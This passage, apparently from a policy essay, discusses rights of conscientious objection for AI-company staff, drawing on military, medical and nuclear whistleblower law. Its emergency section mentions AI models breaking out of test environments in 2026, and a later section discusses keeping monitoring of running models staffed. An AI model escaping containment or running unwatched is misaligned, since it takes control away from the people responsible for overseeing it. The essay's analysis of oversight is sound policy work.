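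A chaplain, the investigating officer and her immediate commander all found her sincere, and two more senior officers supported her. Then a general recommended refusal. He argued that every Army job supports violence at least indirectly, so her beliefs must rule out all of them, although she had named several she was willing to do. He didn't dispute her sincerity, but he suggested that her strong political views might have influenced her.

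The Army's review board sided with Bledsoe and said the general's recommendation had "no basis in fact". In July 2024 a civilian official overruled the board in a single sentence, saying he did not find sufficient evidence. She sued that December. According to *Bledsoe v. The Department of the Army*, a page by ICAP, the Georgetown legal institute that represented her, the Army reconsidered and granted her request on 21 January 2026, at the end of a 26-month process.

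Two other cases resemble hers. The same board found Robert Weilbacher, an atheist medic, sincere, but an official reversed the decision without giving reasons, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Weilbacher v. McHugh* (2015). The board turned down Timothy Watson, an Army doctor, in what the NYCLU, a civil-liberties group that supported him, called a conclusory statement. An appeals court later freed him. All three objectors had lawyers. Someone without a lawyer may never get a mistake corrected, so court cases can't show how common mistakes are.

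### Three ways to test sincerity

The US military examines the belief itself. As a result, it refuses some sincere applicants because they explain themselves badly, changed their minds recently or hold beliefs that the reviewer finds strange, and it approves some insincere applicants who have learned what to say. Good advice also helps sincere applicants. Joy Metzler, an Air Force engineer who won her discharge in 2025, told The War Horse that her counsellors had warned her not to get drawn into arguments about the Second World War.

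Another method is to make objectors accept a burden. Many countries with conscription require them to do civilian work instead, often for longer than military service, on the theory that someone who accepts the longer term is probably sincere. In 2009 Switzerland replaced its hearings on conscience with civilian service one and a half times as long as military service, and the number of objectors it admitted more than tripled within a year. The hearings may have kept sincere people away, or the new system may have attracted people who just preferred civilian work.

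This approach has legal limits. In *Foin v. France* (1999), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a French rule that made objectors do civilian service for twice as long as soldiers served. France defended the rule as a test of sincerity. The committee found it discriminatory because nothing about the civilian work justified the difference.

Testing sincerity by imposing a cost wrongly excludes sincere people who can't afford it and lets through insincere people who don't mind paying. Metzler had to repay more than $150,000 for her education at the Air Force Academy. The repayment works like such a test, though the military doesn't present it as one. She and her husband could manage on his military salary, but an equally sincere officer with no second income might have kept quiet.

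The last method is to approve every objection without questioning it, which protects sincere objectors but also lets through every false claim. West Germany tried this in 1977, when a new law let most conscripts refuse military service with a simple written declaration. Applications rose sharply. The Constitutional Court suspended the law within months and struck it down in 1978. In 1984 the country adopted a mostly written procedure combined with longer civilian service.

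### What a company should ask

Closely examining objectors' beliefs makes more sense when false claims are common. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose a panel catches half of the false claims and wrongly refuses one sincere person in five. If 100 employees object to a project and 90 of them are sincere, the panel will refuse 18 sincere employees and stop five insincere ones. If only 50 are sincere, it will refuse ten sincere employees and stop 25 insincere ones.

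Strict tests of sincerity make more sense when a false claim does a lot of damage. An army that believes a liar loses a soldier, while a company that does so still has the employee, who now works on something else. If the company disbelieves a sincere objector, she must resign or do work she thinks is seriously wrong. A company should therefore accept more false claims than an army would.

A financial cost, such as a pay cut, would be a bad test of sincerity because it would defeat the purpose of the right. It would also put real pressure on a junior engineer with a family while hardly affecting an elite researcher. A milder burden is acceptable. The objector should take on as much other work as she gave up, and she shouldn't get to choose the most attractive project available. This resembles requiring people who refuse military service to do civilian service of the same length.

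For weapons and mass surveillance, the company should ask only which use the employee objects to. For other work, a few paragraphs on what she objects to and why would be enough. Germany asks for a similar statement, but also requires a CV, which the company should not. The company does not need a psychiatric report or her parents' religion, and it should not search her private life for inconsistencies. It should also adopt the US rule that an applicant's political opinions don't by themselves disqualify her, which the general in Bledsoe's case seems to have neglected.

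If an evaluator refuses to approve a shortened safety test, the company should respond to her reasons and doesn't need to judge whether she is sincere. She may dislike the team whose model she is testing and still be right that the test is too short.

### A review that outlasts the project

Developers can adapt and release a model within a few months, so a procedure as slow as the military's would often finish too late. For example, an engineer might join a 17-week project to adapt a model for a military customer.

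| Date in 2027 | Project | Six-month review | Five-day review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The engineer starts work | | |
| 8 March | She learns what the system is for and objects | Review begins | Review begins |
| 15 March | Two weeks of work are complete | Still collecting statements | She wins and moves to other work |
| 25 June | The company delivers the system | Still no decision | She has spent 15 weeks on other work |
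| 8 September | The customer has had the system for nearly 11 weeks | She wins | |

At the military's average of 221 days, she would have waited until 15 October.

A slow review of an employee's objection fails whether or not she keeps working on the system in the meantime. If she has to keep working, she will finish before anyone decides whether she should have been excused. If the company excuses her while it considers the claim, she gets everything she wanted by filing it, whatever the outcome. A long investigation is only useful for a long commitment, such as several years on a defence team.

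### Who should decide

An employee's manager can judge an objection fastest and knows the work best, but also has a deadline to meet. Even the military appoints an investigator from outside a conscientious objector applicant's chain of command. An ethics panel of employees from other teams would be more neutral and could treat similar claims alike, though its members still depend on the company for their jobs. An outside arbitrator is the most independent, but may take weeks to appoint and may need a security clearance for classified work.

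A company can combine them by letting the manager approve a claim but not refuse it:

1. The employee stops the disputed work when she submits her statement. Her manager may approve the objection at once.
2. If he doesn't, three employees with no stake in the project decide within five working days. If they miss the deadline, the objection stands.
3. They may refuse it only if the statement describes no moral objection to the assigned work, or if there is clear evidence that it is false. They must give specific reasons in writing.
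4. No executive may overrule a decision in her favour.
5. She may appeal to an outside arbitrator, who decides within ten working days. She doesn't have to do the work before then.

The third rule reverses the military's burden of proof, and the fourth prevents what happened to Bledsoe and Weilbacher. An insincere employee could still use the appeal to avoid three weeks of work, but the company can limit this by agreeing in advance on an arbitrator who is available at short notice.

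### Strategic claims

An engineer might claim a moral objection to avoid six months of tedious data cleaning for a defence customer. A researcher might object to a rival team's project in the hope of stopping it. There is no good evidence on how often employees of AI companies would make insincere objections, because hardly any of these companies has given employees a formal right to object.

The military offers weak evidence that false claims are not overwhelming. Few people apply, even though success can release them from years of service. But the military's procedure is long and unpleasant enough to deter many cheats, and a company's five-day review would not deter them. Raw Story reports that many of the 2026 applicants had served for more than a decade, so they had a lot to lose. The head of the Center on Conscience and War said his clients feared killing rather than dying, though he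 is an advocate for them.

The US nuclear regulator may be a better guide, since its staff rarely object to documents even though objecting only requires filling in a form. But objecting doesn't lighten their workload, so the comparison is more relevant to attempts to block colleagues than to attempts to escape dull work.

Someone who wants to block a rival gains little by refusing her own assignment, because the company can give it to somebody else. Withholding approval of a safety test or release is more powerful, but it only delays the launch until a senior person answers her. If she has invented a fault, the answer will expose it, and the company can discipline her for lying about the facts.

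Objections made to escape dull work are harder to prevent. The best protection is to assign replacement work that is no more enjoyable. The company should also count objections by project. If most of them concern the most tedious assignments rather than the most controversial ones, the company has reason to ask for fuller statements.

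## Reassigning objectors and keeping the work staffed

When a company excuses an engineer from adapting a model for the military, someone else has to do her share or it doesn't get done. Hospitals have dealt with this problem for half a century. Medicine is the largest test of a right to refuse in ordinary jobs, because staff who object to abortion usually keep their jobs and treat other patients.

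### What medical law requires of objectors

US law requires very little of health workers who object. In 1973, a few months after *Roe v. Wade*, Congress passed the first of the Church Amendments, which are named after Senator Frank Church and appear in the U.S. Code's *Sterilization or abortion* section. A hospital that takes certain federal health funds may not discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal against staff who refuse on moral or religious grounds to assist in abortions or sterilisations, or against staff who have performed them. At institutions with federal grants for biomedical or behavioural research, the same protection covers any lawful health service or research activity. A civil-rights office in the US health department enforces these rules, according to the department's *Guidance on Nondiscrimination Protections under the Church Amendments*.

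The text contains no duty to refer a patient to a willing doctor and no exception for emergencies, although a separate federal law requires hospitals to stabilise emergency patients.

England, Norway and Portugal require an objecting doctor to refer the patient to someone else, according to Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini (2020) in *The impact of gynecologists’ conscientious objection on abortion access*. Italy doesn't, and it also lets doctors refuse to sign the certificate a woman needs before an abortion. But Italian staff can't refuse when their help is indispensable to save the woman's life, according to *“To Be or Not to Be” a Conscientious Objector to Voluntary Abortion*, a survey of health workers. Many objectors dislike referral rules because they think referring a patient makes them part of the abortion.

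Another dispute is whether the right to object should depend on how easily others can do the work. The Christian Legal Society (2023) and other religious groups compared two Catholic doctors, one in New York City and one in rural Kansas. They argued that if regulators weighed conscience against access, the New York doctor would keep her right because other doctors are available, while the Kansas doctor would lose his. The groups think a right of conscience shouldn't vary with geography. But the patient in Kansas may have nowhere else to go.

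### Italy, where most gynaecologists object

In 2023, 57.1% of Italian gynaecologists were registered objectors to abortion, as were 35.1% of anaesthetists and 30.9% of non-medical staff, according to the health ministry's annual report to parliament, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge concernente norme per la tutela* (2026). The rate for gynaecologists has fallen from 71% in 2016, when it ranged by region from 18% in the Aosta Valley to 97% in Molise. *Numeri stabili ma trend in movimento* (2026), from the hospital gynaecologists' association AOGOI, lists the regions with the highest rates in 2023.

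If a share *p* of the staff refuse and the others divide the work equally, each of the others does 1/(1 − *p*) times as much as they would if everyone took part. *The impact of conscientious objection on voluntary abortion in Italy* (Charrier, Bo and colleagues, 2022) uses this ratio to measure the extra load. The last column below applies it to the 2023 rates.

| Region | Gynaecologists who object | Hospitals with a gynaecology or obstetrics ward that offer abortion | Weekly abortions per willing gynaecologist | Load compared with equal sharing |
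| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molise | 91.7% | 33% | 5.9 | 12 times |
| Sicily | 78.6% | 46% | 1.5 | 4.7 times |
| Abruzzo | 75.0% | 50% | 1.3 | 4 times |
| Bolzano | 73.7% | 29% | 1.2 | 3.8 times |
| Puglia | 73.0% | 67% | 1.5 | 3.7 times |
| Campania | 71.4% | 27% | 1.7 | 3.5 times |
| Italy | 57.1% | 61% | 0.8 | 2.3 times |

Eleven objectors out of twelve doctors would produce Molise's objection rate, so one doctor may be doing all the region's abortions. The region once advertised a permanent post for a non-objecting doctor, and nobody applied, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Aborto, in Molise un solo ginecologo non obiettore di coscienza*.

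Still, the service continues. Italian hospitals that provide abortions must do so even when staff object, if necessary by bringing in staff from elsewhere. In 2023, eleven facilities that had no willing gynaecologist on staff did this. Nationally, 80% of women had their abortion within two weeks of getting the certificate, up from 60% in 2011, largely because more women now use pills. Even in Molise the figure was 91.5%. Italy's health ministry concludes that any remaining problems come from local organisation, not the number of objectors.

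Autorino and colleagues, however, found that more women left their region for an abortion when more of its gynaecologists objected. They followed each region from 2002 to 2016, allowing for income, religiosity, birth rates and other differences, and measured how many more abortions its residents had than its own hospitals performed. When the share of objecting gynaecologists rose by ten percentage points, this net outflow typically rose by 2.1 points, from an average of 3% to 5.1%. The increase was about 1.5 points once they allowed for women who also leave the region to give birth, which suggests that some women were looking for better hospitals. They found the same pattern in more than a million individual records, even after excluding women who had only crossed into a neighbouring province.

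The effect on waiting was smaller. A ten-point rise in the share of objectors was associated with a 0.6-point rise in the share of abortions delayed by over four weeks. Outflows were largest in poorer regions, and the researchers detected no effect in regions with an income above €31,000 per person.

These are correlations, and a hospital cutting back its abortion service might cause both more objections and more travel. The study also leaves out women who gave up on getting an abortion or went abroad for one, so it can't show how many went without. But its results are compatible with the ministry's. A country can have enough willing doctors overall and still have too few in a particular town, and richer regions seem better at covering local shortages.

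In Italy, doctors' refusal to perform abortions may also lead more doctors to refuse. The European Committee of Social Rights found in 2016 that doctors who perform abortions were worse off than objectors in workload, tasks and career prospects. That year 71% of gynaecologists objected, although only 27.5% of Italians went to worship weekly. Some gynaecologists probably registered as objectors to avoid spending their careers on abortions. Each one who does so leaves more work for the others, which gives them more reason to object.

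### Countries without a right to refuse

Sweden, Finland and Bulgaria give staff no right to refuse abortion work, so hospitals there don't have to find substitutes. Objectors have to find a different job. This avoids the Italian shortage by keeping objectors out of the profession. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints from two Swedish midwives who couldn't get work because they wouldn't assist in abortions.

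Limiting the number of objectors may not be necessary. According to *Quotas*, a paper that proposes such limits, experts generally accept that individual refusals don't compromise access to abortion in England, Norway and Portugal. Yet Autorino and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of Portugal's gynaecologists refuse to perform abortions. If that is even roughly right, a country can have a larger share of objectors than Italy and still provide the service. Portugal's requirement that objectors refer patients elsewhere may help, but nobody has isolated its effect.

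### The execution that two anaesthetists stopped

California planned to execute Michael Morales, convicted of rape and murder, on 21 February 2006. He argued that the state's three-drug injection might leave him awake and in pain, and his lawyers cited records suggesting that at least six earlier prisoners may have been conscious when they received the later drugs. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty years since the last scheduled execution in California*, federal judge Jeremy Fogel told the state to either fix the drug problem or have medical experts confirm that Morales was unconscious before he received the later drugs.

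The state first proposed that the prison warden do the checking. According to Human Rights Watch, the judge rejected this because the warden had no medical background. Two anaesthetists then agreed to attend, but withdrew hours before the execution after learning that they would have to assist directly. Their objection was selective, since they had been willing to help make sure that the execution was humane. The state found no replacements and called off the execution.

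Replacing the doctors was hard partly because their profession opposed their participation. O'Reilly (2006) reported in *Controversial California ruling focuses on physician role in execution* that medical societies condemned the judge's order and reminded doctors not to take part in executions. Only two states banned doctors from doing so.

California has not executed anyone since the anaesthetists refused, but their refusal explains only part of that twenty-year gap. The state prison department's *Timeline of Lethal Injection Protocol Regulations* lists the later obstacles. In December 2006 the judge ruled that the method, as California practised it, carried an unnecessary risk of extreme pain. State courts later blocked revised procedures because they broke the rules on making regulations, state lawyers rejected new drafts in 2016 and 2017, and the governor declared a moratorium in 2019.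 The refusal itself stopped one execution and gave the court time to examine the method properly.

When others can take over, a refusal excuses the objector without stopping the work. Roughly 2,500 Italian gynaecologists refuse to perform abortions, and the service continues. Two anaesthetists, however, stopped an execution because they couldn't be replaced in time. The judge had forbidden the state to go ahead without someone like them, hardly anyone else was willing, and only hours were left.

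Most engineers at an AI company are in the gynaecologists' position. A few evaluators could be in the anaesthetists' position if a law, a contract or company policy requires a qualified person's approval before a model is released.

### Who takes over the work

Outside emergencies and some safety work, an AI company should excuse an objector even if nobody can replace her. It can then hire someone else, delay the project or drop it. A customer for targeting software can usually wait or buy elsewhere, unlike a hospital patient who needs treatment. Companies will be tempted to excuse only objectors they can easily replace, but that would protect only refusals that make no difference to the project. The Munich tram judgment gives some support to such a condition, since the court worried about how many other drivers might object.

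The simplest solution is to have the objector swap jobs with a willing engineer from another team, who takes over the military work. The same amount of work gets done, apart from the time both spend learning their new jobs. Microsoft offered staff this kind of transfer in 2018 but did not guarantee it. The company should tell the volunteer what the project is for and why the position is open, because a volunteer who finds out later may also object.

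If no volunteer comes forward, managers will want the rest of the team to absorb the work. Italy's experience is a reason to avoid this. The company should limit the extra work, for example to 10% above normal hours for no more than a month, and move the deadline once the team reaches that limit.

The objector should also give her manager her code, notes and passwords, and a list of any faults she knows about, because one that only she knew about could injure someone. She may feel that this handover makes her complicit, as some doctors feel about referral, but a day or two of explanation contributes much less to the project than months of engineering. She shouldn't have to recruit or train her replacement. The hospital co-ordinators in *Doogan* had to find a willing colleague, but at a company that is the manager's job.

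### Promotion and bonuses

The Church Amendments protect both employees who refuse to take part in a procedure and those who agree to, and a company should likewise protect both groups. It should judge the objector on the work she did and not lower her rating for the weeks she spent learning a new job. If the project pays a bonus on delivery, she should get a share for the time she worked on it and her new team's normal bonus after that. Paying her the full project bonus would annoy the colleagues who stayed and give people a reason to object late.

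The company's obligations to the staff who stay are less clear. If they work longer hours, it should pay them for the extra time on the same terms as on any other project. A special bonus for agreeing to do military work would come close to fining people who object. But if the work is unpleasant and does nothing for their careers, willing staff will look for ways to avoid it, as some Italian doctors seem to have done.

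An objector can't claim promotion to lead a team whose main work she declines to do, although the company should offer her a comparable route to promotion elsewhere.

### What counts as an emergency

The model clause already says that nobody may decline work needed to stop immediate and serious harm to people. Without a definition, a manager could call any missed deadline an emergency. The exception should apply only if all four of these conditions hold:

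1. Serious harm to people is happening, or will probably happen within 48 hours.
2. The task is to stop the harm, for example by shutting a system down, cutting off its access or warning those at risk.
3. No qualified and willing person can do it in time.
4. The employee may stop as soon as such a person arrives.

If a model breaks out of a test environment, as models at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, an engineer who objects to the whole project must still help contain it. Launch dates and rivals' releases don't count as emergencies that override an objection.

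The hardest case arises when a military customer reports that its targeting system has failed and that soldiers are in danger. An objector would have to help switch the system off safely, but not to get it working again, and people could die as a result. The Abortion Act, by contrast, requires doctors to perform the act they object to if it is necessary to save the woman. However, a doctor can see which patient she is saving, while almost any military task could be described as saving somebody's life. A company that sells such a system should keep willing engineers on call so that it never depends on an objector.

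### When staff refuse work that makes AI safer

A right to refuse could also make AI more dangerous, because employees could use it to refuse safety work. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to try to get weapon instructions out of it. She may decide that this is wrong in itself, or that a passed test mainly serves to justify a release that shouldn't happen. An engineer who monitors users for signs of misuse may see the job as spying. The model clause lists mass surveillance among the uses that count as seriously wrong, so he might not have to argue the point. Some staff think AI models might be able to suffer, and could object to stress-testing them.

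Losing a product engineer delays a feature, but losing someone who monitors the model could do more damage, because the model keeps running unwatched if nobody notices that they have stopped work.

The right should therefore have three exemptions, each covering a specific duty:

- **Responding to an incident.** Nobody may refuse to help contain one, on the terms above.
- **Monitoring a running model.** An employee must finish her shift and give a month's notice before leaving the rota. An Italian doctor's objection also takes effect only after a month. If the company still can't fill the shift, it should restrict or pause the model. Monitoring the company's own models for misuse or loss of control shouldn't count as mass surveillance, but handing the data to a police force for other purposes could.
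- **Testing for dangerous abilities.** An evaluator may refuse with a month's notice, but the company may not release the model until someone equally qualified has done the test. If she refuses, the release waits.

The last rule copies Judge Fogel's order. He made the execution conditional on a qualified monitor, so the state had to stop when the monitors withdrew. Without that condition, it could have gone ahead with no monitor or with the warden monitoring. If a company may release a model untested, it saves time when its evaluators refuse to test it. Requiring the company to wait gives it a reason to listen to them and to train more evaluators.

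A serious problem with exempting safety work from the right to refuse is that the company decides what counts as safety work, and it could use the label to take the right away. Making a targeting model more reliable is safety work in one sense, and so is testing whether an enemy could hack it. If staff could not refuse such tasks, they would have to improve weapons they object to. The exemption would also put the heaviest restrictions on staff who took safety jobs because they were worried about AI, and it might discourage others from applying.

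The exemptions should therefore be narrow, covering only incidents, shifts and required tests, and never a whole team or anything done for a single customer. Safety research that will take months shouldn't be exempt, since a delay is rarely dangerous and unwilling researchers do poor work. Staff should hear about the notice periods before they accept a monitoring or testing job. The arrangement is still somewhat unfair, because an evaluator who changes her mind may have to spend a month on work she thinks is wrong. That seems acceptable when the alternative is leaving a powerful model unmonitored, but a month should be the maximum.

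### A team of 40

Suppose 40 equally productive engineers need 26 weeks to adapt a model for a military customer, and the company can find six willing engineers on other teams to replace objectors. For simplicity, suppose also that everyone who objects does so at the start and that the replacements need no training.

| | 5% refuse | 20% refuse | 50% refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objectors | 2 | 8 | 20 |
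| Extra work for each remaining engineer if nobody is replaced | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Team size after transfers | 40 | 38 | 26 |
| Extra work for each engineer after transfers, if the deadline stays | None | 5% | 54% |
| Time needed at normal hours | 26 weeks | Just over 27 weeks | 40 weeks |

With two objectors, the company arranges two swaps and the customer notices nothing. With eight, it delivers about a week late or asks everyone to work slightly longer hours. With 20, meeting the deadline would require the remaining engineers to do 50% more work, which would exhaust them and probably produce more objectors. The company therefore has to accept a delay of 14 weeks, shrink the project or give it up.

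Italy copes with a higher rate of refusal than this because abortions take up little of a gynaecologist's week, so those who perform them can take on two or three times as many. The engineers already work on the project full time and couldn't manage twice the load.

The percentages also don't show which employees are refusing. Suppose that four of the 40 run the safety tests that the model must pass before delivery, and none of the six replacements knows how. If the two objectors in the first column are both testers, a three-week round of tests takes six weeks. If the eight in the second column include all four testers, the company can't deliver until it finds others, even though 32 engineers are still willing to work. It could bring in an outside evaluator with the right skills, but the project's manager would not be a suitable substitute.

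## Protecting those who refuse or report from retaliation

An employer has a reason to punish a tester whose refusal delays a delivery by three weeks. Whistleblower laws forbid many kinds of retaliation, but most protect only people who report something, which leaves out employees who just refuse a task.

A law that protects employees who report a danger may not protect what else they do about it, as the British case *Bolton School v Evans* (2006) shows. A technology teacher warned that his school's new computer system was insecure, then broke into it to prove his point. The school gave him a disciplinary warning, and he resigned and sued. The Court of Appeal ruled against him because the school had disciplined him for the break-in, not for what he had reported. An AI company could likewise argue that it dismissed a tester for refusing to approve a model, not for reporting that the model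 was dangerous.

### Contracts that silence staff

Some AI companies have used contracts to stop staff from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention that they had made this promise. Anyone who declined could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, left without signing and said this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back earned shares and released most former employees from the promise.

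The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to allow criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to protect staff who went public after other channels had failed. They did not ask for a right to refuse work. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

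Google DeepMind had a similar clause in its UK contracts. When Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026, she disclosed that hers barred her from criticising the company for life. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori had been prepared to lose her job but thought being sued by Google was a different kind of risk. Her colleagues then checked their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One of them said that even if Google could not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

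Google backed down in stages. In early November an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. Google also dropped the restriction on former staff from new contracts but not from existing ones, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By 1 December it was looking to amend the existing contracts too, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Staff have good reason to want the amendment in writing, because a later executive could abandon a promise not to enforce the clause.

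Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids such clauses where they try to prevent a protected disclosure. A DeepMind researcher could therefore give a regulator evidence that a model was dangerous, whatever her contract said. But a protected disclosure has to convey information, such as a test result. Liguori was largely giving her moral opinion of contracts that newspapers had already described, so the law might not have protected her. Other conscientious objectors are likely to have the same problem, because they often object on moral grounds to facts that are already known.

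### What each law covers

| Law and status | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy | Does it protect refusal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety staff; other employees for breaches of the law only | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Damages, court orders, legal fees | No; an older state law protects refusal to break the law |
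| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff and affected relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or authorities; the public in some cases | Varies by country | No |
| New York Labor Law section 740, in force | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Yes, on the same grounds as reporting |
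| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal officials, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, in force | Employees and many other workers | Several kinds of wrongdoing, or danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer or a regulator; the press under strict conditions | Uncapped compensation | Only in serious and imminent danger |

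SB 53 is the most specific of these laws. It applies to companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strongest protections are for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition could cover a small part of the safety team or, if courts read it broadly, everyone who works on information security. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. A California Assembly committee's analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill included them.

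A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed type, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. As LawAI points out, a danger to 49 people would not qualify. New York's law has no such threshold.

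SB 53 would do little for an engineer told to adapt a model for the Pentagon, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An evaluator told to end a safety test early has a better case. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and a missed weapons capability could kill thousands. But she must have reasonable cause to believe that a specific danger exists, and she might have needed to finish the test to get that evidence.

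If her company earns more than $500 million a year, it must also give her an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on its investigation. She can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a higher standard. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her manager identified and punished her. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't forbid companies from trying to find out who made a report.

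The European directive covers more people and allows public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. But it applies to breaches of EU law, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so the directive would give little help to someone who objected to such a system.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so employees who report a breach would rely on section 740. The federal bill would give staff across the United States somewhere to complain about lawful but dangerous conduct. It will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before its term ends in January 2027.

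### Who has to prove what

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so a case often depends on who has to prove the reason for a dismissal. Under section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower rules, the employee must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one, in the action taken against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not reported anything.

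If an evaluator reports a danger on Monday and loses her job in a round of layoffs on Friday, the timing helps her show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence that it had already chosen her, such as a layoff list dated the week before. If the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 could show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need equally strong evidence for its "breach of trust" explanation.

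The rule doesn't help the evaluator much if she also refused to approve the model. The company can openly say that it fired her for refusing. Unless another law protects the refusal, that is a legitimate reason, and the company only needs to show that it would have fired her for refusing even if she hadn't made the report.

California's law protects employees better through court orders than through fines. A court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue the order, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too low to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The main deterrents are damages, legal costs and bad publicity.

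### The nuclear workers' right to refuse

The US Energy Reorganization Act protects reporting and refusing in the same provision, to which Congress added the refusal clause in 1992. The text, published by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, as *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, forbids employers to punish a worker for refusing to take part in a practice that is illegal under nuclear law, if she had told her employer about the alleged illegality. It protects her pay and working conditions as well as her job. The law covers nuclear power companies and their contractors and subcontractors, so a plant can't avoid it by hiring testers through another firm.

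A typical case has four steps:

1. A technician's supervisor tells her to sign for a valve inspection that nobody has done. She replies that signing would break the plant's safety rules.
2. She refuses to sign.
3. If her employer punishes her, she has 180 days to complain to OSHA, which investigates.
4. If she shows that her refusal contributed to the punishment, her employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. If it can't, the Labor Department can order it to reinstate her with back pay and compensation.

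The first step gives the employer a chance to correct the problem or explain why the practice is legal. It also creates a record, which makes it harder for the company to claim later that she was just being difficult. The law also covers acts that are part of an employee's ordinary duties, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act*. This is important for testers and inspectors, whose job is often to object.

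Protection may end once the employer has properly addressed the worker's concern. In *Pensyl v. Catalytic* (1984), decided before the refusal clause existed, the US Labor Secretary held that a nuclear worker could refuse work he reasonably and honestly believed was unsafe until responsible managers, and government inspectors if appropriate, had investigated, found the work safe and adequately explained why. An AI company could adopt the same rule for disputes about facts, such as whether a test has covered a known weakness. The rule would not suit an objection to weapons, because explaining how well the system works will not satisfy someone who thinks its purpose is wrong.

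The list of protected acts is also limited. The Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* describes a case in which a review board rejected a claim because nothing the employee had done fit the law's categories. Someone who hesitates and asks questions but never identifies a violation may have no protection.

### When the dangerous work is lawful

The nuclear clause works because plants have detailed safety rules. A federal nuclear regulation extends workers' right of refusal to cover practices that violate requirements made under the nuclear statutes. Those requirements cover much of what happens in a plant, so a worker who sees something dangerous can often name the rule it breaks.

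An AI researcher who refuses work on grounds of conscience usually can't point to a law that the work would break. Training a more capable model is legal even if she thinks it may escape human control, and writing targeting software for the Pentagon is generally legal too. If Congress copied the clause that protects nuclear workers who refuse illegal work and replaced "nuclear" with "AI", the new clause would protect an engineer who refused to falsify a safety report, but not a researcher who refused either of these tasks.

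SB 53 narrows the gap slightly. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. Suppose a company commits in its framework to a four-week test for biological weapons risks, and a manager orders the evaluator to stop after two. Obeying the order could then be unlawful, and California's older rule on refusing to break the law might protect her if she refused.

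If protection for refusing work depends on a company's own safety promises, the company can avoid it by promising less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". An employee can hardly prove that her company broke a promise to consider something. Protecting refusals based on these promises could also encourage companies to make them vaguer.

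New York's section 740 is a better template. It protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. This could cover an evaluator who has seen a model give working instructions for a weapon. A researcher who expects the next model to be uncontrollable would struggle to show that the danger was specific. A court might also decide that "public" safety doesn't include the safety of people in a foreign war.

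A statute for AI could combine the two laws by protecting employees who first tell their employer and then refuse work that they reasonably believe is unlawful, breaks the company's published safety commitments, or poses a specific and substantial danger to people anywhere. This would cover most refusals based on safety, but employees who object to a lawful surveillance system that injures nobody would still need a separate right of conscience.

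### Thirty whistleblowers

There is little systematic evidence on what makes people report wrongdoing. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly chose 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, mainly using interviews and news reports, and recorded details such as the person's motives and what happened afterwards.

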